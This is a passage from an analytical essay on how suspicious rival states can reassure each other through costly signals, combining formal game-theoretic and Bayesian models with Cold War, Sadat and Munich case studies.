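| 0.8 | 0.08 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.32 | Nobody dares to make the concession |

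In the middle row, a trustworthy state has a 20 per cent chance of facing a trustworthy rival, in which case restraint earns it 1 point now (half of 2) and 2 points later. It has an 80 per cent chance of being exploited, in which case it loses half a point. Restraint therefore earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Arming would earn an average of 0.1, because it gains half a point from a trustworthy rival and nothing afterwards. An untrustworthy state that showed restraint would give up an immediate gain and risk being exploited, so it prefers to arm, even though this reveals that it is untrustworthy.

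At this level of trust, the types separate when the first-round stakes are between 0.40 and about 0.67. For any trust *t* between zero and one half, these payoffs give a lower limit of 2*t* and an upper limit of 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The upper limit is always larger, so some concession always works. This is Kydd's main result. He wrote in his 2005 book that peaceful states can reach cooperation "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". States that trust each other less have to start with a smaller concession.

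The gesture also has to be more exact when trust is lower. With trust at 0.05, the stakes must be between 0.100 and 0.111. With trust at 0.01, they must be between 0.0200 and 0.0204, and no government can measure the importance of a troop withdrawal that precisely. Other payoffs would give other figures, but the result is hard for very suspicious rivals to apply, even though it shows that reassurance is possible in theory.

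How a concession outside the range fails depends on trust and the stakes. If trust starts fairly high and the stakes are low, all states show restraint in the first round, so nobody learns who is trustworthy, and trustworthy states then trust some rivals who exploit them. If trust is low and the stakes are high, trustworthy and untrustworthy states both arm throughout, as offensive realists expect. If trust and stakes are both low, some untrustworthy states fake restraint, and trustworthy ones respond to it only some of the time.

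### What the result depends on

Kydd's central condition is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This follows from the game's assumption that both types care about their security and lose the same amount if a rival exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type gives up something it wants when it declines to exploit. The untrustworthy type therefore always loses more by showing restraint.

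The game also assumes that states can make the first issue the right size, that each sees clearly what the other has done, and that neither power nor intentions change between rounds. Some of these assumptions are more plausible than others. States can use satellites to count each other's missiles, for example, but some issues, such as an alliance, are hard to divide into smaller offers.

Kydd also makes a less obvious assumption about what each state expects the other to do. Mutual arming in both rounds is also an equilibrium of the game, at every level of trust, because restraint is pointless against a rival who will arm whatever happens. Kydd leaves this equilibrium out, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the ground that states that trust each other enough would hardly settle on it when they could do better. That is reasonable for states with some trust, but two rivals who expect the worst might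 well settle on it, and then neither would make the first concession. Kydd has therefore shown that trustworthy states can reassure each other, but not that they will.

The states must also act on probabilities, which a worst-case planner does not do. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states, since a rational state cannot ignore the evidence that a costly concession provides. They allow that the theory may still describe how people behave, and players in their laboratory test of the game cooperated less often than Kydd's model predicts.

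### How far a signal should move a belief

In the best case, every trustworthy state makes the concession and no untrustworthy one does, so this one choice shows whether a state is trustworthy. Real concessions are less clear because some trustworthy governments are too frightened or too divided at home to make them, and some untrustworthy ones make them to deceive.

In these cases, the receiver's trust can be updated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Let *t* be the receiver's prior trust (its trust before the signal), *a* the share of trustworthy rivals that would send the signal, and *b* the share of untrustworthy rivals that would. After seeing the signal, the receiver's trust should be *ta* / (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*).

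Suppose prior trust is 0.2, and the receiver believes that 90 per cent of trustworthy rivals and 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones would send the signal. Out of 100 rivals, 18 of the 20 trustworthy ones and 8 of the 80 untrustworthy ones would send it. Of those 26 senders, 18 are trustworthy, so one signal raises the receiver's trust from 0.2 to 0.69, well above the threshold of one half.

| Trust before | Trustworthy rivals that would signal | Untrustworthy rivals that would signal | Trust after |
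|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 90% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 80% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 0.32 after one signal, 0.81 after two |
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0 |

In the second row, the receiver starts with the same trust and sees the same act, but believes that 80 per cent of untrustworthy rivals would fake it. Now 64 untrustworthy rivals send the signal along with the 18 trustworthy ones, and trust reaches only 0.22. The receiver has weighed the evidence correctly, given its belief about fakes, and its policy stays the same.

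The third row describes a receiver that is much more suspicious at the start but believes that fakes are rare. One signal raises its trust to 0.32, which is too low for restraint, and a second signal of the same quality raises it to 0.81. The second figure assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that an untrustworthy state that faked the first is no more likely than other untrustworthy states to fake the second. Two conciliatory speeches by the same minister would hardly be independent. If every state that faked the first signal were certain to fake the second, the second signal would leave trust at about 0.3.

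These two receivers might sound alike in a debate, since both arm and both call the rival dangerous, but one doubts that the rival is trustworthy and the other doubts that reassuring signals are genuine. Repetition works well on a low prior, so a rival facing that kind of distrust can make several moderate concessions of different kinds and wait. It works badly on a receiver that expects fakes: with the numbers in the second row, trust would need twelve independent signals to pass one half. The rival would do better to find one act that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by taking, so that the receiver can no longer believe that 80 per cent of such states would imitate it.

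A bad-faith belief corresponds to the extreme of either problem. If a receiver's prior that its rival is trustworthy is exactly zero, no signal can change it, however much the sender gives up to send it, because any evidence is multiplied by zero. A receiver's belief also stays the same, whatever its prior, if it thinks trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals are equally likely to send any given signal. Dulles seems closer to the second case, since he had an explanation ready for each friendly Soviet act. A prior of zero is the formal version of the racial certainty that Johnston describes, at least for a believer who admits no exceptions.

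Trust also falls when an expected signal doesn't come. For the receiver in the first row, it falls from 0.20 to about 0.03, because most trustworthy rivals would have sent the signal. A trustworthy government that finds a concession too risky or too embarrassing may therefore look worse than if nobody had suggested the concession.

### Uncertainty on both sides

Kydd models states that doubt each other's motives. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model two states that can be certain of each other's good motives and still fail to cooperate. Neither state knows for certain whether current military technology favours attack or defence. Each receives its own estimate, and the two estimates may differ very slightly.

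A state whose estimate shows a clear advantage for attack will arm. A state with a slightly more comforting estimate will also arm, because it knows that its rival's estimate may be slightly worse than its own, in which case the rival will arm. The same reasoning then applies to a state with a slightly better estimate still, and so on upwards. In the simplest version of the model, the only condition for this is a trust threshold above one half, since a state then arms when its rival is as likely as not to arm. Both states arm in the only equilibrium, however favourable their estimates are.

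No foreign minister reasons through an endless chain of this kind, and Acharya and Ramsay offer it as a metaphor for leaders' fears about how others see them. They also let the states talk before choosing and find that in many situations talking does not help. Yoder and Haynes point out that the states give up nothing by talking, so the model is not evidence against costly signals and, if anything, supports using them.

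Mutual uncertainty can also make reassurance easier. Kydd assumes that everyone knows which acts are cooperative, but on many issues that depends on what the other side wants. Haynes and Yoder (2020) model such issues in *Offsetting Uncertainty*. Suppose a government is considering a larger role in a regional dispute and has no idea whether its rival would see this as help or as interference. It cannot fake cooperation, because it doesn't know what the rival would see as cooperative. It may as well do what it wants, so the rival can learn its real aims from its behaviour. Haynes and Yoder illustrate the argument with the split between China and the Soviet Union and draw implications for US-China relations.

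This good news probably applies less to arms than to diplomacy. Almost any government would welcome a cut in the missiles aimed at it, and an untrustworthy rival knows this. It can also be hard to tell which issue a state has in mind. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, observes that a hostile state has reason to claim that its uncooperative acts concern issues that matter little to the other state, and that its cooperative acts concern issues that matter a lot to it. A state that withdraws from one region may have given up conquest, or may never have wanted that region.

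### Promises that a stronger state would break

Rivals could still have reason to fight even if they knew each other's aims perfectly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses states that know everything about each other but cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both better off. They may still fight if a large, rapid shift in power is coming.

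Suppose two states will share territory worth 1 point a year for ten years. Today the stronger one would win a war with probability 0.8, the winner would take everything, and the fighting would destroy a tenth of the value. War now is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10, or 7.2 points, to the stronger state and 1.8 to the weaker, so both would prefer a peaceful division of 7.5 and 2.5. But suppose that after one year their chances of winning will be reversed. The newly strong state could then get 0.72 points a year by fighting, so it would leave the other at most 0.28. The declining state can therefore expect at most 1 point from peace in the first year and 0.28 in each of the next nine, or 3.52 in total. Because this is less than the 7.2 points it expects from war now, it attacks.

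The rising state might sincerely promise the 7.5 points today, but Powell explains that it would want to break that promise once it was strong, and the declining state can foresee this. A costly signal of present good will doesn't help much, because both sides already know each other's present aims. A slower shift would help, because the rising state could then compensate its rival a little at a time. So would an arrangement that left the declining state able to defend itself afterwards. Copeland's worry about a rising neighbour has the same structure.

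Powell thinks that the same mechanism explains both attacks by states that fear losing the advantage of striking first and conflicts over territory that would make its owner stronger. He also uses the approach of the Second World War to show that learning about a rival can make war more likely. Britain went to war in 1939 because it had grown more confident, after Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, not because it remained unsure of his demands. Days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the Prime Minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

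Shifts in power also make signals less informative. A rising state has an incentive to behave well while it is weak, whatever its long-run aims, because bad behaviour would bring opposition and slow its rise. Yoder applies this to China in the early 2000s. China's cooperation with American-led institutions was consistent with peaceful aims, but some American observers noticed that a hostile China would have cooperated too. In the updating example's terms, they believed that *b* was nearly as high as *a*. China could do little to change that belief by cooperating more, and the United States hedged by competing with China in ways short of war.

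### Concessions that are too dangerous to make

Kydd's result holds only if there are concessions that a trustworthy state can survive making. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that such concessions are rarer than optimists suppose, because acts that prove a state's motives often leave it more exposed to an aggressor.

The game can show when vulnerability to exploitation makes reassurance impossible. Suppose the trustworthy state would lose 10 points from being exploited instead of 1, perhaps because it has no natural frontiers while its rival is protected by an ocean. With trust at 0.2, it will now take a risk in the first round only if the stakes are no more than about 5 per cent of the second round's. If the untrustworthy type would still lose only 1 point, it will fake restraint whenever the first-round stakes are below 40 per cent. No concession is then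 both small enough for the trustworthy state to risk and large enough to deter faking. If the untrustworthy type would also lose 10 points, reassurance becomes possible again, but only for a very narrow range of stakes, at about 5 per cent. Kydd's argument can therefore hold even when exploitation would be very damaging, but it fails when the peaceful state has much more to fear from a mistake than the hostile state does.

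That can easily happen when there are third parties. Yoder notes that a trustworthy government that cuts its army to calm one neighbour may tempt another to take advantage, as may one that becomes economically dependent. Arms control has a related difficulty, because a treaty that treats both sides equally or favours the signaller may also appeal to an untrustworthy state. Yoder argues that a treaty has to favour the receiver to be convincing, but even a peaceful signaller has reason to dislike such terms.

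Montgomery concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. Jervis thought that the dilemma almost disappears when observers can tell them apart and defence has the advantage, but Montgomery argues that ambitious states will then choose defence too. The choice therefore reveals little, and a state has to make much larger concessions to prove its motives. If attack has the advantage, choosing defence reveals more but leaves the state less safe for the same spending, a drawback that Glaser and Kydd both acknowledge.

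I think the two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Where defence has a clear advantage, states learn little about each other's motives, but they also need to know them less, because a hostile neighbour would find it hard to attack. Reassurance matters most where attack is easy, which is also where the state offering it takes the greatest risk.

### Four ways of paying for a signal

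A concession is only one way to make a signal costly. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of cost in 1997, and Quek (2020) added two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Quek sorts the four by when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards.

| | The sender bears the cost whatever it does next | The cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
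|---|---|---|
| **Paid in advance** | Sunk costs, such as building a nuclear base in an allied country | Reducible costs, such as building bomb shelters |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs, such as running and guarding that base | Tied hands, such as a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon |

A sender cannot recover a sunk cost after paying it. The United States, for example, cannot recover what it spends on building a nuclear base abroad, whether or not it later defends the host country. Installment costs continue after that. Quek cites $384 million for the special infrastructure at existing airbases in Europe and estimates that maintaining a single nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. He also includes the risk of accidents and loss of control.

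A sender ties its hands by ensuring that it will suffer if it breaks its word. President Kennedy's public announcement of the blockade of Cuba in October 1962 did this, because backing down afterwards would have lost him support. The blockade also carried installment costs, since he expected it to last for months.

Reducible costs, a less familiar type, are those the sender incurs in advance but partly recovers if it does what it said it would. Bomb shelters are expensive and do little to win a battle, but they reduce the losses from war for a government that means to fight. On the day he announced the blockade, Kennedy also said that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence separately reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received that report just before he proposed a peaceful settlement.

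These examples all signal a willingness to fight, but the same categories apply to reassurance. A state could incur a sunk cost by destroying missiles that it cannot quickly replace. It could keep its armoured divisions far from the border and pay every year for the longer supply lines, or sign a treaty that penalises breaches. It could incur a reducible cost by converting a tank factory to make tractors, because it would recover the expense only by continuing to make them.

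Tied-hands signals are attractive because a sender who keeps its word never incurs the penalty, but they are harder to arrange for a promise of restraint than for a threat. Yoder argues that voters often punish a leader for backing down from a threat but may not mind if the leader breaks a promise to an adversary. Allies might object, but only some states have allies who care about the promise and could do without the alliance. Governments that want to reassure a rival therefore tend to rely on signals with sunk costs, which honest states also bear.

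Installments seem well suited to a rival who worries about the future, since they show a commitment that continues after the first announcement. But a later government may be able to stop paying. Quek distinguishes payments the sender can stop from those it cannot escape, for example because dismantling an installation would cost more than keeping it. If the sender can stop, he thinks it may also need to tie its hands, so that stopping costs more than continuing.

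## Historical attempts to reassure a suspicious rival

In most formal models, the receiver knows what the sender gives up or risks by sending a signal. Real governments have had to guess, often with unreliable figures and little knowledge of what was happening in the other capital. To compare past attempts fairly, we need the same facts about each one: what the receiver believed beforehand, what the sender offered and gave up, how the receiver read the offer, and what changed afterwards. Cold War attempts are among the best documented because American archives preserve much of what officials told each other in private.

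### Dulles and the Soviet concessions of 1955 and 1956

During the Second World War, Dulles hoped, like Roosevelt, that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate afterwards. According to American Heritage's *Which Way America Dulles Always Knew*, his suspicion came largely after the Yalta conference of February 1945, as it did for most Americans. So he had already changed his mind about the Soviet Union once before he became Secretary of State in 1953.

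Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied how a leader's whole view of the world affects his picture of another country, using Secretary of State John Foster Dulles as the case. He collected Dulles's public statements as Secretary, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress, and scored their judgments of the Soviet Union on four scales: whether its policy was friendly or hostile, whether it was strong or weak, whether its policies were succeeding or failing, and whether it was good or bad in general. When Dulles saw less hostility, he also tended to see more weakness and failure, while his general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly improved. Holsti concluded that Dulles thought Soviet leaders behaved better only when they had to.

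A Secretary of State has reasons to sound more severe in public than in private, since he wants allies to keep arming and Congress to keep paying. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) makes it possible to check for this, because it uses the minutes of private meetings to study how American officials read nine Soviet attempts at reassurance. Dulles said much the same in private as in public.

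Austria is the clearest example. American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied the country since 1945. In April 1953, a month after Stalin's death, President Eisenhower listed acts that would show Soviet good faith, including a treaty restoring Austrian independence. Secretary of State Dulles called Austria the clearest test of Soviet intentions after Korea. When the Soviet foreign minister refused to make concessions in early 1954, the American embassy in Vienna concluded that Soviet troops would stay indefinitely. A year later Moscow conceded every disputed point, and the foreign ministers signed the treaty on 15 May 1955.

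Dulles explained away the Soviet move even though he had named it as the test of Soviet intentions. He told the National Security Council that it was the most significant since the end of the war, but he took it as a sign of "a greater degree of weakness". He and Eisenhower also thought that its real target was Germany, because a neutral Austria might tempt the Germans to leave the Western alliance and become neutral too. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, wrote that Germany was not the basic motive, but his colleagues soon dismissed his view.

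Bowen treats this as a misreading, which is a little too simple. He describes the Soviet withdrawal from Austria as unilateral, but the Western armies left too, and Austria's neutrality cut NATO's most direct land route between West Germany and Italy. He accepts that Soviet leaders probably hoped to influence the German question. The Americans were wrong to think that this hope ruled out a sincere wish for better relations.

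The troop cuts followed a similar course. The Soviet Union announced cuts of 640,000 men in August 1955 and 1.2 million in May 1956. In January 1956 Dulles had said that conventional forces gave the Soviet Union its greatest advantages over the United States, and that manpower was the hardest thing to get any country to reduce. By May 1957 he was telling American ambassadors that manpower was "the most meaningless thing to talk about", because the discharged men were trained and could quickly return to their units. At a press conference he agreed that he would rather have Soviet soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs.

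Some of the American doubts were reasonable. Moscow had never published detailed figures for its forces, so nobody in Washington could tell how large the army would be after the cuts. Eisenhower thought the Soviets were copying his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons and reducing the army, and he would not have called his own reductions a gesture of goodwill. In the autumn of 1956, Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary.

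Dulles had made the argument from Soviet weakness before the cuts, saying in November 1955 that the burden of arms was so heavy that Moscow might reduce its forces without any agreement. Bowen finds that Khrushchev did want to move money into the civilian economy, but that he also wanted to reduce tension and faced opposition from his own army. If poverty would have forced any Soviet leader to make the cuts, they were poor evidence of peaceful aims and no evidence of hostile ones.

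The United States made no matching reduction. According to Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, Eisenhower and Dulles did change their views of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death and after the concessions of 1955.

### Osgood's small steps and Kennedy's test halt

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, expected a suspicious rival to dismiss any single concession, so he proposed a long series of them. He described the scheme in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

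One side announces that it wants to reduce tension and then makes a small concession without bargaining for anything in return. It says beforehand what it will do and when, chooses actions the rival can check, and carries them out on schedule even if the rival has not responded. It invites a response but lets the rival choose what kind. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists firmly enough to restore the previous position and then tries again. Throughout, it keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to defend itself.

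The first steps are supposed to be safe, so a hostile state could imitate them without much risk. Osgood relied on the steps adding up. A rival can dismiss one act as a trick, but a hostile state would have to sacrifice a lot to keep up the trick for years and on several issues. Announcing the steps in advance also makes it harder to say later that outside pressure forced them. Even so, the scheme might not have worked on Dulles, who could have attributed a long series of concessions to a long period of weakness.

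The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that John F. Kennedy had come close to testing the theory, and described the attempt in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). On 10 June 1963, Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington. The Cuban missile crisis had taken place only eight months earlier, so each side had a grim view of the other. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

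Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to full status for the Hungarian delegation at the UN. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said the Soviet Union would stop making strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. In October Kennedy approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. The exchange slowed during the autumn, and his assassination in November ended it.

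Etzioni considered this good evidence that unilateral gestures can start a sequence of mutual ones. The events do fit this idea, but most of the concessions required little sacrifice. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, and missiles were already replacing bombers. The Cuban missile crisis had also just frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, so he had reasons to want calmer relations with Washington whatever Kennedy said. The test ban lasted, but both countries went on testing underground and building missiles.

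### Sadat in Jerusalem

President Anwar Sadat of Egypt tried a single large gesture instead. Egypt and Israel had fought repeatedly since 1948, and in October 1973 Egypt had disguised a surprise attack as a military exercise, starting another war. When Sadat said in November 1977 that he was willing to speak to the Israeli parliament, the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned in a newspaper interview that the visit might be cover for another attack.

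Sadat spoke in Jerusalem on 20 November. He said that Egypt would accept Israel and live with it in peace, but he still demanded all the land that Israel had captured in 1967 and a state for the Palestinians. The visit itself was his concession, because no Arab leader had publicly visited Israel before and going there amounted to recognizing it. His foreign minister resigned over it, and several Arab governments broke with him. The Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979, and Islamist militants in the army killed Sadat in 1981. A leader who only wanted to disguise an attack could have done so at far less risk to himself.

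Sadat's visit changed many Israelis' view of Egypt almost overnight, which made it easier for their government to negotiate. Talks over the terms soon stalled, however, and the two sides needed American mediation at Camp David in September 1978 to agree on the outline of the peace treaty they signed in March 1979. Israel then returned the Sinai peninsula in stages, with limits on Egyptian forces there and outside observers to check them. Israeli and Egyptian envoys had met secretly in Morocco two months before the visit, so Sadat had not acted blindly. Still, the visit persuaded many people who knew nothing of those talks, and the treaty has outlived him by more than four decades.

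Sadat's gesture fits an argument Bowen makes about the Soviet cases. He thinks officials judging a signal care about who will suffer for it, as well as how much. A dictator can let his people bear the consequences of most failed policies, but he cannot easily escape the anger of his own generals or party. A gesture that offends them is therefore more convincing, because it puts his own job at risk. The theory does not always work. Soviet leaders took risks at home in 1972 for an agreement on basic principles of conduct between the superpowers, but the Nixon administration still attached little importance to it.

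### Gorbachev and Reagan

Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and by the end of that year Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks on nuclear arms. Reagan was building up American forces, but he was also starting to worry about a nuclear war that nobody intended. When Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, American intelligence agencies and most senior officials still regarded Soviet aims as hostile.

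Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they nearly agreed on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Reagan would not accept limits on his missile defence programme. In December 1987 they signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side also let the other inspect its missile bases, which Moscow had resisted for decades.

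These terms required substantial Soviet concessions and favoured the United States, so they should have been persuasive. They persuaded Reagan up to a point. In Moscow in the spring of 1988, he said his words about an evil empire belonged to another time. Bowen notes that Reagan's opinion of communism never changed and that he revised his view of Soviet intentions only from 1987, after several meetings. Many of his officials thought Gorbachev was sincere but the rest of the Kremlin was not.

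American critics of the treaty complained that it left the huge Soviet army in Europe untouched while removing some of the missiles that deterred it. Gorbachev took this complaint seriously and, as Booth and Wheeler note, offered to remove the forces that looked most threatening. His generals and much of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, opposed unilateral cuts. He got their consent to the general plan by leaving out the numbers.

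On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also pull out units trained to land behind enemy lines or cross rivers under fire. These details mattered because a country that plans only to defend itself has much less use for such units.

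The CIA had not expected a Soviet cut of half a million troops. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's office of Soviet analysis, told senators shortly afterwards that his analysts had struggled to get a hearing for a possible cut of even 50,000 or 60,000. If they had predicted half a million a week earlier, he said, people would have called them crazy.

### The Bush administration's pause

On the day of the speech, Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev in New York. Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States supported his reforms. Bush said that he wanted to build on what Reagan and Gorbachev had done but needed time to work out his policy. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev had charmed Reagan into going too far. In January 1989 Scowcroft said on television that Gorbachev was interested in "making trouble within the Western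 alliance" and had found that a peace offensive worked better than bluster.

The new administration believed that the cuts were genuine. Bowen distinguishes whether a signal is sincere from whether the sender's country has changed its aims, two judgements that people often confuse. Bush and Scowcroft accepted that Gorbachev was sincere and had taken a real risk, but they doubted that he would last. If the generals threw him out, his successor might reverse everything. American officials had reacted in much the same way in 1960, when they believed that Khrushchev was making a large troop cut but stayed wary of the Soviet Union.

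Dulles had dismissed Soviet concessions because he thought weakness at home had forced them on leaders who were risking nothing. Gorbachev was plainly risking something, and the Americans worried that he had risked too much. A reforming leader cannot control very precisely how much political risk his gestures carry, yet Bowen concludes that they are most convincing when they endanger his position somewhat but do not seem likely to end his career.

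The worry about Gorbachev's survival was sensible. Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Their coup collapsed, and by then what he had done would have been very hard to undo, because the governments of Eastern Europe had changed and Soviet troops were going home.

Bush remained cautious for most of 1989. In May he said that Moscow would have to earn a new relationship, since it had made promises before and then returned to militarism. In September an intelligence estimate found that the announced cuts had lengthened the time the Soviet bloc would need to prepare an attack but had not removed its ability to launch one. Bowen dates the start of Bush's change of view to his meeting with Gorbachev at Malta in December. It is hard to know how much the meeting itself contributed, because the Berlin Wall had opened three weeks earlier, communist governments were falling across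 Eastern Europe, and the Soviet army was staying in its barracks. An aggressive Soviet Union would have had strong reason to stop those governments from falling, and doing so would have been easier than attacking the West.

The political scientist William Wohlforth found it striking how many unprecedented gestures Gorbachev had to make before American doubts subsided, and how few the Americans had to make in return.

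### Reassurance or decline?

Wohlforth is also a leading advocate of a rival explanation, in which the end of the Cold War owed much more to Soviet economic decline. He and Stephen Brooks set it out in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the armed forces and the Eastern European allies cost a great deal, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were making Western firms more efficient. On this account, Gorbachev retreated because the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete.

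The Americans could see the Soviet decline too. Before the Washington summit of 1987, Frank Carlucci, then Reagan's national security adviser, said that the Soviets needed more from the United States than it needed from them. In 1989 some intelligence analysts thought that Gorbachev only wanted a breathing space. A hostile but exhausted country might well cut its army, so the cuts alone could not prove that the Soviet Union was no longer hostile.

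Economic decline does not explain the timing very well, though. The economy was already in trouble under Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country between 1982 and 1985 and offered nothing comparable. Oil prices fell in 1986 and made matters worse, which supports the economic explanation a little. But in a 2002 reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, Robert English argued that Soviet intellectuals had been developing the new ideas about security for years, and that a different leader could have responded to the same decline with more repression and a harder line. Gorbachev's generals knew about the economic trouble and still opposed unilateral cuts.

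The two accounts also answer partly different questions. Decline helps to explain why Moscow made concessions, but not why Reagan believed in them earlier than Bush did, since both men had much the same information about the Soviet economy. Even if the Americans had known exactly what Gorbachev intended, they might not have been able to predict where his policy would lead. The CIA's *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy* describes the agency's struggle to depict change in a country whose own leaders could not foresee the consequences of their decisions.

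American fears probably subsided both because the Soviet Union seemed less willing to attack and because it became less able to as it withdrew its divisions. A worst-case planner would care only about the reduced ability. Both changes happened in the same months, so historians cannot easily tell how much reassurance achieved by itself.

### Britain and Hitler

Many British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake, hoping that a fairer settlement than the Treaty of Versailles might satisfy Germany. Hitler encouraged this hope with speeches about peace and a non-aggression pact with Poland in 1934. He gave up very little by doing so, since he could break these promises once he was stronger, as he later did.

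Britain also made concessions to Germany. In June 1935 it agreed that Germany could build a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of the British one, although the Treaty of Versailles had set much lower limits. In March 1936 it accepted the return of German troops to the Rhineland, which the treaty had forbidden. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, flew to Germany three times in September 1938 and agreed at Munich that Hitler could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. After the first meeting he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word, but Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939.

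Hitler read these concessions as weakness. They also made Germany stronger, because the Sudetenland contained the fortifications Czechoslovakia relied on. Czechoslovakia could not get those defences back, whereas a state that destroys some of its own missiles to reassure a rival can usually build more. As Herz argued, reassurance would not have changed Hitler's ambitions.

Chamberlain was less naive than his reputation suggests. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in 2008 that British leaders were partly buying time to rearm, because they thought Britain was too weak to fight. If so, they took the German threat more seriously than their hopeful public statements suggested. But Chamberlain also hoped, wrongly, that Munich would bring a lasting peace.

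*The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) summarizes the lesson many people carried from Munich into the Cold War as "appeasing aggressive dictators is useless". Anyone who reasons this way will be slow to believe that a Soviet concession is sincere and even slower to offer concessions of their own.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Chamberlain trusted his impression of Hitler, and Reagan trusted his impression of Gorbachev. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo thinks this is typical of leaders. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses archival records to study three cases: British judgements of Nazi Germany before the war, the Carter administration's judgements of the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration's in its second term.

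She found that leaders and their closest advisers paid most attention to vivid information, especially their own impressions from private meetings, and to evidence that fitted what they already believed. They often neglected the costly signals that theorists consider most informative. Intelligence services looked mainly at the rival's military forces, because they had the staff and expertise to count them. A president and his analysts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same country even if neither had missed any secret information.

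American records show that leaders sometimes treat odd details as evidence. In March 1972 Richard Nixon and his chief arms negotiator, Gerard Smith, discussed whether the Soviet delegation was becoming serious about a treaty. Smith reported that the Russians were keeping more normal hours and drinking less.

Leaders in the same government may also disagree because they start from different beliefs. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, felt that events had proved him right about Soviet expansion. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, still argued that the invasion should not decide the fate of the arms treaty the United States and the Soviet Union had signed that summer.

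Yarhi-Milo's finding makes reassurance more complicated than in the formal models, because a sender may have to persuade both a leader who cares about personal contact and a bureaucracy that counts tanks. Gorbachev eventually persuaded both. Bowen is less convinced that personal contact matters. He found that meetings mattered in the strategic arms negotiations under Carter, but saw no sign that meeting Gorbachev in December 1988 affected how Bush interpreted the troop cut.

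In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler argues that costly signals often fail because suspicious leaders interpret them in light of their suspicion, so trust has to come first. He says two leaders can build that trust by meeting face to face and forming a bond, after which each interprets the other's actions more accurately. His main example of success is Reagan and Gorbachev. This would explain why Reagan, who had spent many hours with Gorbachev, believed him sooner than Scowcroft did.

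But Chamberlain also spent hours with Hitler. A meeting can make a leader more confident in his judgment of a rival without making that judgment more accurate, and a skilful liar has more to gain from one than an honest person does. Wheeler does not claim that every meeting creates trust, and he would want the bond to be mutual, which it plainly wasn't at Munich. That is easier to see afterwards, because a leader who leaves a summit feeling he has found a partner cannot check whether the partner feels the same.

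Trust between two leaders may also fail to bind their governments. Wheeler studies India and Pakistan, whose prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met warmly at Lahore in February 1999, nine months after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops were already moving into Indian-held positions near Kargil, in Kashmir, and by the summer the two armies were fighting there. How much Sharif knew about the operation is still in dispute. The Pakistani army overthrew him that October.

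### The trouble with counting successes

Archives are good evidence of how particular people read a particular act. The minutes on Austria, for example, show Dulles and Eisenhower explaining away a concession they had asked for, which no statistical study would have shown. Archives are weaker evidence of what caused a change of mind, since leaders receive many signals at once and do not always record their reasons.

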